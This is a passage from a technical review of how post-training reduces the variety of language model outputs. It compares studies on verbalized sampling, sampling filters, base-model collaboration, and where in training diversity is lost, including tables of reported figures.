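Some variety is harmful. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) sorts prompts into eight types according to the differences a user would care about. Asking which Spanish-speaking country is largest has one right answer, as does asking how many divisors 196 has, though the second can be solved in several ways. Riddles should differ in their creative elements. On questions with one correct answer, higher temperatures and general requests for diversity led models to give about two different answers on average, so at least one had to be wrong.

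Jain and colleagues also asked people to label 105 pairs of answers as meaningfully different or not. Model judges given criteria for which differences mattered in each type of task agreed closely with the majority (correlations of 0.90 to 0.94). The correlation for embedding distance was lower, at 0.78.

The apparent trade-off between variety and quality also depended heavily on how both were measured. For GPT-4o's answers, sampling methods that increased variety in vocabulary seemed to reduce quality considerably when a reward model scored it. The reduction almost disappeared when judges scored both variety and quality by criteria suited to the task. This experiment compared ways of sampling post-trained models, so it provides little evidence about what post-training removed, and GPT-4o was one of the judges of its own answers. Jain and colleagues have only preliminary experiments on the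 effect of post-training itself, in which meaningful variety did not necessarily collapse.

Simple measures of diversity can mislead in other ways. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) found that measures based on wording often fail on low-quality text, while measures based on content remain reliable. Varied wording in a base model's poor answers is therefore weak evidence of varied content. According to *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026), as uncertainty about the next token rises, differences in meaning between samples increase almost three times as steeply in fine-tuned models as in base models. A large fall in the branching factor could therefore come with a smaller fall in variety of meaning, though the steeper slope doesn't rule out a large loss.

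Results on stories are harder to reconcile with the optimistic view. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compares base and instruction-tuned models on stories that begin "Once upon a time", measuring variety by the entropy of labels that describe each story's content. The instruction-tuned models' stories were much less varied under every prompting method, and those from the larger instruction-tuned models were generally the least varied. A base model doesn't need to follow instructions to continue "Once upon a time", so failed attempts probably explain less of its variety here than in programming. However, the measure also counts incoherent stories, so we can't tell from it how many good ones disappeared.

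### The number of samples and the cost of checking them

Shypula and colleagues drew 32 answers per prompt, but someone building a dataset may draw thousands, and the model with more effective diversity at 32 samples may have less at 1,000. Suppose 100 samples from a base model contain 20 valid answers, all distinct, while 100 from a post-trained model contain 90 valid answers, 40 of them distinct. The post-trained model has twice the effective diversity. At 1,000 samples, it may have leveled off near 45 distinct valid answers while the base model has reached 150.

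A simple formula reproduces these invented numbers closely. If each sample is valid with probability v, and valid answers are spread evenly over M meanings, the expected number of distinct valid answers after n samples is

M · [1 − (1 − v/M)^n]

The table uses v = 0.2 and M = 330 for the base model, and v = 0.9 and M = 45 for the post-trained one.

| Samples | Distinct valid answers, base model | Distinct valid answers, post-trained model |
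|---|---|---|
| 32 | 6 | 21 |
| 100 | 19 | 39 |
| 240 | 45 | 45 |
| 1,000 | 150 | 45 |

At first the count rises by about v per sample, so the more reliable model leads. Later it approaches M, and the model with the wider range overtakes. Real models favour some answers over others, so their counts would level off more gradually. Still, an experiment with 32 samples would show the post-trained model more than three times ahead and give no hint of the reversal. Shypula and colleagues raise a similar concern about model size. Small models produced more distinct programs per parameter than large ones, and the researchers want to know whether some kinds of model run out sooner when people draw more samples. (Pass@k curves for base and post-trained models can cross in the same way.)

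In the machine translation experiments of *Ladders in Chaos* (2026), a second independent translation was identical to the first about 90% of the time. When the model could see its earlier translations, it hardly repeated itself at first, but in later rounds it did so more often than it did when sampling independently. This repetition may be a minor problem in translation, where a sentence often has only a few good versions, but it would be a serious one in story writing.

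A base model's wider range is useful only if finding the valid answers is practical. In the example, it takes about 109 samples from the post-trained model to get 40 distinct valid answers, and about 213 from the base model. If a person needs two minutes to check each sample, checking takes 3.6 hours for the post-trained model and 7.1 for the base model. Getting 100 distinct valid answers would take about 600 samples and 20 hours of checking with the base model, while the post-trained model would never produce that many. If a program can check each sample in a fraction of a second, the base model's 80% failure rate hardly matters. So the case for base models is stronger in programming, where tests can reject bad code, than in generating research ideas that an expert has to read.

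A post-trained model can also act as the filter. In the "tandem" setup from *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), an instruction-tuned model chooses among candidate continuations, and the results remain nearly as varied as the base model's output. This makes it easy to filter even text that no program can check, but the instruction-tuned model's preferences then determine which unusual answers survive.

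## The case that the variety survives and can be recovered without retraining

Some researchers think that much of a model's variety survives post-training, and that asking for one answer at a time brings out the most typical one. If so, it may be possible to recover the variety without retraining the model or returning to the base model. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, who trace diversity loss partly to raters' preference for typical text, five direct requests for a joke about cars produced the same joke every time, about a flat tyre and a fork in the road. A different kind of prompt produced five different jokes, including one about a Jedi's Toyota, so the model could evidently produce more than one. Similarly, West and Potts's models came closer to an even spread when they gave ten random numbers at once.

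### Asking for a distribution

In verbalized sampling, a prompting method from Zhang and colleagues, the user asks for five answers and a probability for each, and tells the model either to sample from the full distribution or to keep to answers whose probability is below a threshold such as 0.10. A program then splits the reply into separate answers. Someone building a dataset keeps all five and repeats the request, so 30 answers take six requests. Someone who needs a single answer, such as the next turn in a simulated conversation, draws one of the five, either at random or in proportion to the stated probabilities. In one variant, the model reasons before it lists its answers. In another, the user asks for five more within the same conversation, so the new answers can depend on the earlier ones.

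The argument for the method starts from the extreme case of a model that always gives its most likely reply to a prompt. Suppose the base model tells three equally good jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If the user asks for one joke, the narrow model always tells the first. If the user asks for a list of three, it always returns the same list, but the list contains all three jokes, so picking one at random gives each a one-third chance. If the user asks for three jokes with probabilities, the reply is also the same every time, but if the stated probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20%, picking a joke according to them reproduces the base model's distribution exactly. If the stated probabilities are slightly off, the recovered distribution is off by the same amount.

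This proves that such a reply can carry the base model's distribution, not that real replies do. The proof also requires the reply to list every possible answer, which is feasible for US states but not for stories. The model in the argument always gives the same reply, so it would return the same five stories however often the user asked. The method can supply 30 different stories only if real models are less narrow than that. Most of the results also don't use the stated probabilities, because Zhang and colleagues usually counted every answer on the list instead of drawing answers by their probabilities.

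### How much variety comes back

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on poems, stories and jokes, with 100 prompts for each and 30 answers per prompt. Mean embedding distance was 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as with direct requests. People also rated the answers as more varied. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), pairs of poems scored 1.90 with direct requests, 2.07 with a plain list and 2.39 with verbalized sampling. Pairs of jokes scored 1.83, 2.93 and 3.01, so the plain list accounted for nearly all of the gain.

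Stronger models benefited more from verbalized sampling. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as their smaller versions. Plain lists and the standard form of verbalized sampling both lowered quality, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but they lowered it less in the larger models. In those models, the variants that added reasoning or several turns improved quality. The best models are now much stronger than these, so the method should work better on them if the trend has continued.

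The researchers tested how much of a base model's variety verbalized sampling recovers by comparing the training stages of Tulu 3 70B on poems. The base model scored 45.4 out of 100 for variety. With direct requests, the model scored 20.8 after SFT and 10.8 after DPO, which is 24% of the base model's score. With verbalized sampling, it scored about 30 after DPO, or 66.8% of the base model's score. The missing third of the base model's variety may include off-topic text as well as good poetry, because the measure counts both as variety.

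Verbalized sampling also produced a wider range of answers to 40 questions with many short answers, such as naming a US state. Nearly all the answers were correct, and their frequencies were closer to those in a large collection of training text. In simulated conversations about giving to a charity, the method brought donations closer to those of real people. GPT-4.1 with verbalized sampling matched a smaller model fine-tuned on the human conversations.

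Their most practical test checked whether the extra variety makes better training data. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote 1,000 competition math questions under each prompting method, and Qwen3-32B wrote the solutions. The researchers then fine-tuned three small Qwen models on each set and tested them on three math benchmarks.

| Source of the training questions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
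| No fine-tuning | 32.8% |
| Direct requests | 30.6% |
| Direct requests, reasoning first | 33.7% |
| One question per turn in a conversation | 33.2% |
| Plain list of five | 34.3% |
| Verbalized sampling, standard | 36.1% |
| Verbalized sampling, reasoning first | 36.9% |
| Verbalized sampling, several turns | 37.5% |

Training on questions from direct requests made the models worse. Asking for a plain list accounted for 3.7 points of the 6.9-point gap between direct requests and the best variant. The standard form of verbalized sampling scored 1.8 points higher than the plain list, and this comparison is the fairest test of whether asking for probabilities helps. The advantage averaged 2.7 points for questions from GPT-4.1 but 0.8 for questions from Gemini. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from variety, because the prompts may also change how difficult the questions are.

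### Whether the probabilities add anything to a list

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares verbalized sampling with simply prompting a model for as many valid answers as possible. Its measure is the total quality score of all the distinct answers, divided by the highest possible total. The table gives the results for 50 answers per question.

| Questions | Model | Plain list | Verbalized sampling |
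|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers from a fixed set | Llama 8B | 88.6% | 79.2% |
| Short answers from a fixed set | GPT-4o | 89.8% | 68.6% |
| Open-ended | Llama 8B | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Open-ended | GPT-4o | 11.0% | 7.3% |

The plain list scored higher in every comparison, and by a wider margin with GPT-4o, the stronger model. Most of the gap seems to come from where the request appeared and how it was worded. Versions that put the request in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's message) scored lower whether or not they asked for probabilities. So these results don't show that asking for probabilities does harm, but they give little reason to think it is essential.

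Asking for a list of answers increases variety but lowers quality scores. With a model picked at random from 18 for each prompt, 50 single-answer requests yielded an average of 13.7 distinct answers, with a mean quality score of 4.9 from a reward model. Lists yielded 27.8 distinct answers with a mean score of 3.7. On another set of prompts, listed answers were about two-thirds shorter than single ones, and answers later in a list were worse. This may be acceptable to a user collecting short suggestions, but probably not to one who needs 50 full-length stories. The reward model may exaggerate the drop in quality if it favors typical text, as raters do.

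A replication on small models was more favourable than Zhang and colleagues' own results would suggest for models of this size. In *PRISM*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested verbalized sampling on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They took 100 prompts from each of two collections and generated 30 long pieces of fiction per prompt. Compared with ordinary sampling, variety rose by 11 to 15 points out of 100, and quality rose by 1 to 7 points. But PRISM, the training method that the paper proposes, achieved similar variety with quality scores 6 to 9 points higher than verbalized sampling. The comparison didn't include a plain list, so it doesn't show whether the probabilities matter.

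### What the stated probabilities match

The probabilities a model states for different answers can be close to how often those answers appear in training text. When Claude 4 Sonnet gave probabilities for the 50 US states, their average over ten trials had a KL divergence of only 0.12 from the states' frequencies in a public training dataset.

The probabilities a model states are a poor guide to what it does when someone asks it for one answer. According to *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026), a model told that a coin lands heads 70% of the time can state that figure accurately but won't produce heads at that rate. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) found that repeated single draws failed statistical tests against the distribution that the prompt requested.

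Verbalized sampling depends on this mismatch. If a model accurately reported how often it produces each joke, it might give the most typical one a probability of 95%, and drawing from those probabilities would recover almost none of the lost variety.

For longer texts, the stated probabilities have no clear meaning. A model is extremely unlikely to write any particular 300-word story, so a stated probability of 0.08 can at most describe a type of story. Asking for answers with probabilities below 0.10 probably acts as an instruction to be unusual. This seems to work, since variety increased when Zhang and colleagues lowered the threshold.

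*Failure to Mix* (2025) suggests a simpler reason why lists help. As the requested probability of answering "1" rose, models switched abruptly from almost never giving that answer to almost always giving it. When they gave two answers in one reply, the first followed the same pattern, but the second seemed to compensate for the first. Each answer in a list can depend on the ones before it, which is impossible across separate requests.

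### The limits of temperature and filters

A user could instead leave the prompt alone and change how the program samples. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sampling More, Getting Less* why this recovers so little variety. At single steps in a piece of writing, they tried many possible next tokens, let the model finish the text after each one, and had a judge model decide whether the result was acceptable. Many good tokens had very low probabilities and were mixed in with bad ones, so a higher temperature can't bring back the good tokens without the bad.

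Filters can't separate them either, because each one keeps every token above some cut-off in the ranking. Top-k, for example, keeps the k most likely tokens, and min-p drops tokens that are much less likely than the top one. The researchers compared these filters with a program that, for the first two steps, used only tokens already labelled as acceptable. The program scored 0.40 on an embedding-based measure of variety. Top-k scored 0.33, min-p 0.29 and top-p 0.25, each at its best setting that kept at least 80% of answers valid.

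Temperature would have a problem even if every valid token outranked every invalid one. Banayeeanzade and colleagues define diversity as the effective number of valid answers (the exponential of their entropy) divided by the total number of valid answers. If token probabilities fall off geometrically down the ranking, then

diversity ≤ e^(−mc)

where m is the number of points at which an answer could validly continue in more than one way. The value of c approaches ln 2, or about 0.69, as the required share of valid answers approaches 100%. In that limit, every such point at least halves the share of the valid range that the model effectively uses, and ten of them leave less than a thousandth.

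One of their experiments supports the view that the variety survives. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a random US state and set the cut-off at each step using the number of valid tokens, but not which tokens were valid. With suitable temperatures, every answer was a real state and all the states were equally likely. The model had ranked all the valid options above the invalid ones, and ordinary filters cut the list in the wrong place. The method worked less well for random digits, and it relies on a count of valid tokens, which nobody can know in advance for the next word of a story.

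### Random strings as seeds

In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) have the model write a random string and then use it to choose an answer. One way to do this is to add up the characters' numerical codes and take the remainder after dividing by the number of options. The string "k7Qz" has codes 107, 55, 81 and 122, which add up to 365. Dividing by 3 leaves a remainder of 2, and if remainders of 0, 1 and 2 stand for rock, paper and scissors, the model plays scissors. For a coin that should land heads 30% of the time, the model could divide by 10 and call heads on remainders of 0, 1 or 2. The same string leaves a remainder of 5, so the answer is tails.

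The string doesn't need to be perfectly random, because adding many characters together evens out their biases. If the characters are independent and the distribution of each one's remainder is a distance d from uniform (on a scale from 0 to 1), each extra character multiplies an upper bound on the final choice's bias by 2d. For example, the bound halves with each character when d = 0.25.

The string method helps a lot on simple choices. GPT-4o's score without the method shows that it answered tails on all 1,000 flips of the 30–70 coin. The method reduced its deviation from the target by 92%. With DeepSeek-R1, the method did about as well as a real random number generator.

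For open-ended requests the gain is smaller. Misaki and Akiba drew eight answers per prompt from DeepSeek-R1 on NoveltyBench, a benchmark of requests with many good answers. Ordinary prompting at the recommended temperature of 0.6 gave 4.70 distinct answers on average, and the string method gave 6.19. Raising the temperature to 1.0 gave 5.57, over half of the string method's improvement, with a slightly higher score for usefulness (6.03 against 5.92). But the string method works on models whose temperature users can't change, and its requests can run in parallel because no answer depends on another. It tends to fail on models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters, which may get the arithmetic wrong.

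When answers have to be correct, what varies in the prompt matters as well. *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers* (2026) studied a model that writes proofs for a computer to check. Increasing the number of attempts from 32 to 64 solved no more theorems, but extra attempts kept solving more when the prompts contained different proof outlines. Adding irrelevant comments made the results worse, so randomness alone wasn't enough.

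### Borrowing variety from the base model

*Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes BACo, a method that runs a base model and its post-trained version together and switches between them as they write. In the most successful version, the post-trained model supplies punctuation and formatting. The base model supplies any other token for which its top choice has a probability below a threshold, which suggests that several continuations are plausible, and the post-trained model supplies the rest. Raising the threshold lets the base model write more of the text and makes the output more varied. BACo switches models only at word boundaries, because the two models may split the same word into different tokens.

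In ten answers to the same prompt, Llama-3-8B averaged 8.13 distinct meanings and a reward-model score of 1.28, while its Instruct version averaged 2.58 distinct meanings and a score of 7.62. Wang and colleagues report that BACo improved diversity and quality jointly by 21.3% over the strongest competing method that needs no retraining. Four expert annotators also compared it with the post-trained model alone. On NoveltyBench, they rated BACo's quality at 4.04 out of 5 against 2.83 and found its answers more varied in 79% of comparisons. Its advantage was smaller on requests from real chatbot users, where they rated its quality at 3.83 against 3.44 and found its answers more varied in 64% of comparisons. The annotators agreed well about quality but much less about diversity. At high thresholds, BACo's answers tend to end too early.

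BACo recovers variety without retraining, but the variety seems to come from the base model. When Wang and colleagues paired two post-trained models instead, they got almost no improvement. BACo is therefore weak evidence that post-trained models retain the variety themselves, and it works only for models whose developers also release the base version.

### Evidence that the loss is in the weights

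Karouzos and colleagues found that switching off a reasoning model's written reasoning didn't restore variety, which suggests that training had built the loss into the weights. That is compatible with the success of prompts that ask for a list. Post-training could change the weights so that the model almost always gives the same joke when asked for one, but can still give others when prompted differently. A model that could no longer give the missing answers even when explicitly asked would be harder to reconcile with the view that variety survives.

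Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, produced that result deliberately. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side of a disagreement about values, such as individualism over collectivism, in multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions. The models soon chose the trained side by default on nearly all new questions. With more training, they also became worse at following explicit instructions to answer from the other side. When they failed, they gave the trained answer regardless of which side the prompt requested. In most failures, the models could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view, and outright refusal explained only a small share.

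The training was far more one-sided than a normal assistant's, and the decline came later when models answered in their own words. Still, the result shows that strong enough post-training can stop a model from giving some answers even when asked for them directly. Further fine-tuning on questions about which answer matches which view restored much of the lost ability while mostly preserving the default preference. The ability therefore probably wasn't erased permanently, but restoring it took more training, which isn't an option for someone who can only change the prompt or the sampling settings.

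## Where variety is lost and how much is lost among correct answers

The dispute between the three views depends on which stage of post-training reduces variety, because that determines what a developer would have to change. It also depends on how much variety is lost among correct answers, since losing wrong answers does no harm. Karouzos and colleagues measured both in Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers released a copy of the model after every stage. They compared 13 versions, each with 7 billion parameters and all trained from one base model, on 15 tasks that included summaries, stories, mathematics and code. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.6 and measured the mean embedding distance between them.

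### Three routes from one base model

Two of the lines, Think and Instruct, go through SFT, DPO and RLVR. The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the Instruct models answer directly. Six other models, called RL-Zero, go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows how much each stage changed variety, as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over the 15 tasks.

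| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

In both of the longer lines, most of the loss came at SFT, before the model was trained on any comparisons between answers. Raters' preference for typical text therefore can't have caused that loss directly, though it may have caused some of it indirectly, because other post-trained models generated many of the SFT example answers.

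The loss varies widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, SFT removed only 8% of the base model's variety in the Instruct line, and DPO removed 48%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DPO restored 21 points of variety in the same line, and reinforcement learning then removed 37 points.

The 93% for RL-Zero is a weak argument for skipping SFT and DPO, because most of these models also improved much less, and training that changes a model little will naturally preserve most of its variety. With one attempt at each GSM8K problem, they solved between 50% and 61%, close to the base model's 56%, while the finished Instruct and Think models solved about 80% and 93%. In comparisons scored by a judge model, RL-Zero stories beat the base model's only about half the time, whereas stories from the finished Think and Instruct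 models won more than 97% of the time. One RL-Zero version trained for longer on code is stronger evidence. Its success rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, rose from 1.6% to 66.5%, and its answers as a whole remained as varied as the base model's.

The Instruct line's SFT started from the Think model that had already gone through SFT, rather than from the base model, which complicates the comparison between the two. The second round of SFT raised average variety from 38% to 62% of the base model's level, so Instruct's 38% loss is the net result of both rounds. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this increase to the data. Two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the Think examples, while the Instruct examples came from a wider range of sources, including several versions of GPT. But the second round also dropped the written reasoning and added new kinds of task, and retraining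 a narrowed model may have effects of its own. Isolating the effect of the data would require training a separate copy of the base model on each set. The result does show that more SFT can restore some of the variety that earlier SFT removed.

Two other studies also find that most of the narrowing happens early in post-training. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, tested the older 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 with a measure that needs no embeddings. They gave a separate base model nine answers to a prompt and measured how hard a tenth was for it to predict. The tenth is easy to predict if the answers repeat one another. Random characters are always hard to predict, so they multiplied this difficulty by a score for how plausible each answer was. On 150 general requests, the result fell from 0.481 for the base model to 0.329 after SFT, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281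 after RLVR, so SFT accounted for about three-quarters of the drop. They generated at most 100 tokens per answer, so the scores mostly describe how answers begin, which is where Yang and colleagues found the strongest narrowing.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, compared the training stages of Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 on 100 open-ended requests from Infinity-Chat. After SFT, the answers to one request already read like paraphrases of one another, and the set of requests with the most uniform answers barely changed in later stages. But DPO still removed about a third of the embedding distance left after SFT in Tulu 3 70B, and about an eighth in Olmo 3 32B. The Tulu result fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that DPO roughly halved the diversity left after SFT in the same model's poems.

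### Temperature and model size

A temperature of 0.6 may suit some of these models better than others. Karouzos and colleagues retested the base model at its recommended settings and found that the shared settings had lowered its variety by 11% on average. Compared with the base model's higher figure, the finished Think model would keep about a third of the variety instead of 38%. The researchers didn't retest the post-trained models at the higher temperature, so the true gap could be larger or smaller. The stages would probably rank the same by lost variety at a higher temperature, because Khoriaty and colleagues found that SFT reduced variety the most at a temperature of 1.0.

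Model size is a bigger concern, because the main result comes from one model family at 7 billion parameters and companies deploy much larger models. The evidence suggests the loss grows with size. In the story experiment from *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, which included models of up to 72 billion parameters, larger base models produced more varied output than smaller ones, while larger instruction-tuned models produced less varied output when prompted directly.

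### What SFT copies from its examples

SFT can remove variety without any reward. Let q(y) be the share of each answer y among the training examples for a prompt, and π(y) the probability that the model gives it. SFT minimizes

−Σ q(y) log π(y) = H(q) + KL(q, π)

where H(q) is the entropy of the examples. Training can't change the examples, so the best it can do is to make the second term zero by matching π to q. A perfectly fitted model is exactly as varied as the answers it learned from, however varied it was before.

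In the earlier example, the base model tells three good jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, which gives an effective number of jokes (the exponential of the entropy) of 2.8. If one teacher model writes all the training examples and tells the first joke 90% of the time and each of the others 5%, the trained model's effective number falls to 1.5. Adding a second teacher with the same probabilities changes nothing. Adding one that instead tells the second joke 90% of the time and each of the others 5% raises the number to 2.4. More teachers help to the extent that their outputs differ, and the outputs of two reasoning models with similar training may not differ much.

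Most real datasets have only one answer per prompt, so a perfect fit would leave no variety on the training prompts. How much survives on new prompts depends on how the model generalizes. As expected from this, *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* found that the more closely a model fitted its SFT data, the less varied its output was, and that adding more examples of the same kind reduced variety further. Larger models fit the data more closely, which could explain why they lose more variety.

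Replacing the teacher models with people doesn't seem to be an easy fix. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026), fine-tuning on human-written teaching material mostly added little variety in teaching methods. SFT on essay feedback was an exception, but the model still differed from its human examples. Questions appeared in 41.5% of its comments, compared with 27% of the human comments, and its vocabulary within each type of comment was smaller and more repetitive.

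### Whether the favourites come from pretraining

Fortier and colleagues propose that the narrowing starts even earlier, and that SFT only reveals outputs the base model already favoured. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model on 950 general instructions and 30 metaphors of the form "[topic] is a [image]". None of the 30 metaphors concerned the five topics they planned to test or used the images they expected for those topics. They then asked the model for 100 metaphors on each of the five topics.

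The model now most often compared time to a river, nostalgia to a photograph, doubt to a shadow and language to a map, while its metaphors for hope were more varied. On average, the most common image made up 39% of the answers, even though the model had learned only a format.

Next, they added one example metaphor for each topic, using the same wording in the training and test prompts. When the example used the image the model already favoured, that image's average share rose to 69%. When it used the sixth most common image, that image appeared in only 1% to 12% of answers. The model didn't adopt implausible images from food, such as time as a sandwich, after a single example, but it did after five to seven copies.

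The third experiment used base models with no fine-tuning. Given the words "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", Llama 3.1 produced images ranging from a rubber band to a worm. When "Sure! Happy to help." came before the same words, 87% of its answers compared time to a river. Olmo 3 and Qwen3 favoured a thief, in 85% and 76% of answers. On the other topics, the most common image appeared in 16% to 56% of answers. Some of the contrast with the plain prompt may be an artefact, because answers to the plain prompt often ignored the expected form and the program that extracted the images couldn't always find one.

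This is good evidence that the content of the favourites comes from pretraining, at least for stock images like these, because the river was not in the SFT examples that brought it out. It is much weaker evidence that pretraining causes the loss of variety. The same base model gives varied metaphors in one context and rivers in another, and SFT makes the second context the normal one. Someone comparing the model before and after SFT will therefore see variety disappear at SFT, wherever the loss originates.

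The prompts with examples support this reading. Llama 3.1 answered "river" 82% of the time after three well-known metaphors, but 27% of the time after three less conventional ones, when most of its other answers were spread over 26 images. Clichéd examples make clichéd answers more likely, so the base model's most common answer depends on what kind of text it seems to be continuing. People who use a base model for its variety can therefore lose much of that variety if they give it an assistant-style prompt.

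Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify convergence but can't introduce it, which goes further than their results support. Five to seven copies of an example, less than 1% of a training set of about a thousand, were enough to teach the model that time is a sandwich. Commercial datasets contain millions of examples, and when one or two teachers write them, the same habits recur far more than seven times. One-sided training by Dierking and colleagues, whether with SFT, DPO or RLHF, changed a model's default even when the model had first leaned the other way.

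Pretraining may also be less separate from post-training than its name suggests. Recent web text contains many chatbot answers, so a base model given "Sure! Happy to help." may be imitating post-trained models. Fortier and colleagues suspect something like this in Qwen3, which needed less prompting to converge, but they didn't examine any of the models' training data. In a preliminary check, an image's frequency in pretraining text didn't by itself predict whether the models would favour it.

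### Templates, reasoning and the weights

If SFT ties narrow answers to a context, removing that context should bring some variety back. The most obvious context to remove is the chat template, the fixed markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five post-trained models the same requests with the template and as bare text, at a temperature of 1.0. The bare text produced more variety in 41 of 45 comparisons. On one set of short stories, the mean embedding distance for Llama-3-8B-Instruct doubled from 0.19 to 0.38.

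The template's conversational layout matters more than its exact markers. Replacing the markers with meaningless ones, or with plain labels for user and assistant, recovered only part of the variety. Keeping the template and telling the model to be creative usually helped less than removing the template.

The added variety comes with lower accuracy. In a further experiment, Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama base model with the template. It solved 39% of GSM8K problems with the template and 24% without it, slightly below the base model's 26%. Without the template, the tuned model seems to revert towards the base model's behaviour, including its errors. The higher variety scores therefore don't measure how many more good answers a user would get.

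They also trained a version with no template. It solved 44% of the GSM8K problems, so the template isn't necessary for the benefits of SFT. Its answers to factual questions were much more varied than those of the template-trained model, but its short stories were only slightly more varied (0.40 against 0.36). So the template can trigger narrow answers, but a model can also learn to give them without it.

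Written reasoning is another possible cause. Karouzos and colleagues switched it off in the Think models by supplying an empty reasoning section, and concluded that this restored no variety. That is roughly right for mathematics, where accuracy on GSM8K fell from 93% to 75%, and for questions about values. But in their summaries of Reddit posts, mean distance doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. Most of this added variety is probably not useful, because the share of summaries that a judge preferred to the reference fell from 38% to 12.5%. The models had also never learned to answer without reasoning, so the test can't show how varied their answers would be if they had.

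### Removed errors and narrower correct answers

To find out whether good answers disappear along with bad ones, Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks on which a program can check the answers. They measured variety twice, first among all 16 answers to a prompt and then among the correct ones only, where there were at least two. If post-training merely removed errors, the first number would fall and the second would stay the same. The share of the loss that comes from narrowing is therefore

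(fall in variety among correct answers) / (fall in variety among all answers)

The table applies this to the averages for the base model and the finished Instruct model. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, and MBPP consists of short programming problems.

| Task | All answers | Correct answers only | Share from narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
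| IFEval | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH-Algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH-Geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

The paper's main text gives shares of 83% for IFEval, 57% to 64% for mathematics, 38% for MBPP and under 10% for HumanEval. Most are close enough to those in the table, but the MBPP figure leads to the opposite conclusion. The text has probably swapped narrowing with removed errors, since 38% is 100% minus the table's 62%. A second measure also points to real narrowing on MBPP. It compares the structure of correct programs on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common), and it fell from 0.93 for the base model to 0.69 for Instruct and 0.59 for Think.

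HumanEval is the only task where removing errors explains nearly all of the lost variety, but its result is also the least reliable. The base model solved only 14% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, so very few problems have two correct programs to compare. The paper also reports an average accuracy of 18% for the same model, which is impossible under the same scoring because average accuracy can't exceed the share of problems solved at least once.

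On five of the six tasks, most of the measured loss was among correct answers. This is evidence against the view that post-training mostly removes bad answers, but it is weaker than it looks from the percentages, because the base model's correct answers weren't very varied before post-training. On GSM8K their Vendi score was 1.7, which means they were about as varied as 1.7 completely different answers. The finished models' correct answers scored between 1.3 and 1.6 on most of the six tasks. The base model also got only about half of its 16 answers right, while Think got about 15 right, so effective diversity can rise even as correct answers become more alike.

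The comparison may understate the narrowing because a base model's correct answers come mostly from the easier problems, while a post-trained model's also include harder ones. If harder problems allow more varied solutions, they raise the post-trained model's measured diversity more than the base model's.

The figures for the Think models may instead understate their variety. Karouzos and colleagues deleted the written reasoning before measuring diversity, so two answers that the model reached by quite different methods can look the same, whereas the base model's working is part of its answer. The Instruct models write no separate reasoning, which makes the figures in the table more reliable than those for Think. The study doesn't show whether Think's hidden solutions to a problem vary, which matters to anyone who wants worked solutions as training data.

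### What majority voting gains

Karouzos and colleagues also tested majority voting over the 16 answers. On GSM8K, voting raised the base model's accuracy from 56.0% to 80.4% and Think's from 93.0% to 93.4%. The researchers attribute Think's small gain to its near-identical answers, but there was little room for a larger one. Voting can't produce a correct answer that appears in none of the samples, and each model found a correct answer to only 94% to 97% of the problems in 16 attempts. Even with voting, the base model was about 13 points less accurate than a single answer from Think.

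Comparing models of equal accuracy is more informative. On algebra, the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics and the Think model with its reasoning switched off both got about 49% right with one attempt. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and voting added 15 points to its accuracy, compared with 7 for the Think model.

The variety of the correct solutions can't be the reason, because a vote counts only final answers, so ten identical solutions count the same as ten different ones. The result depends on whether a model makes the same mistake every time. In 16 attempts per problem, the RL-Zero model found at least one correct answer to 79% of the algebra problems and the Think model to 68%, so the Think model was wrong on every attempt for more of them. Similar correct solutions may be a sign of this repetition without causing it.

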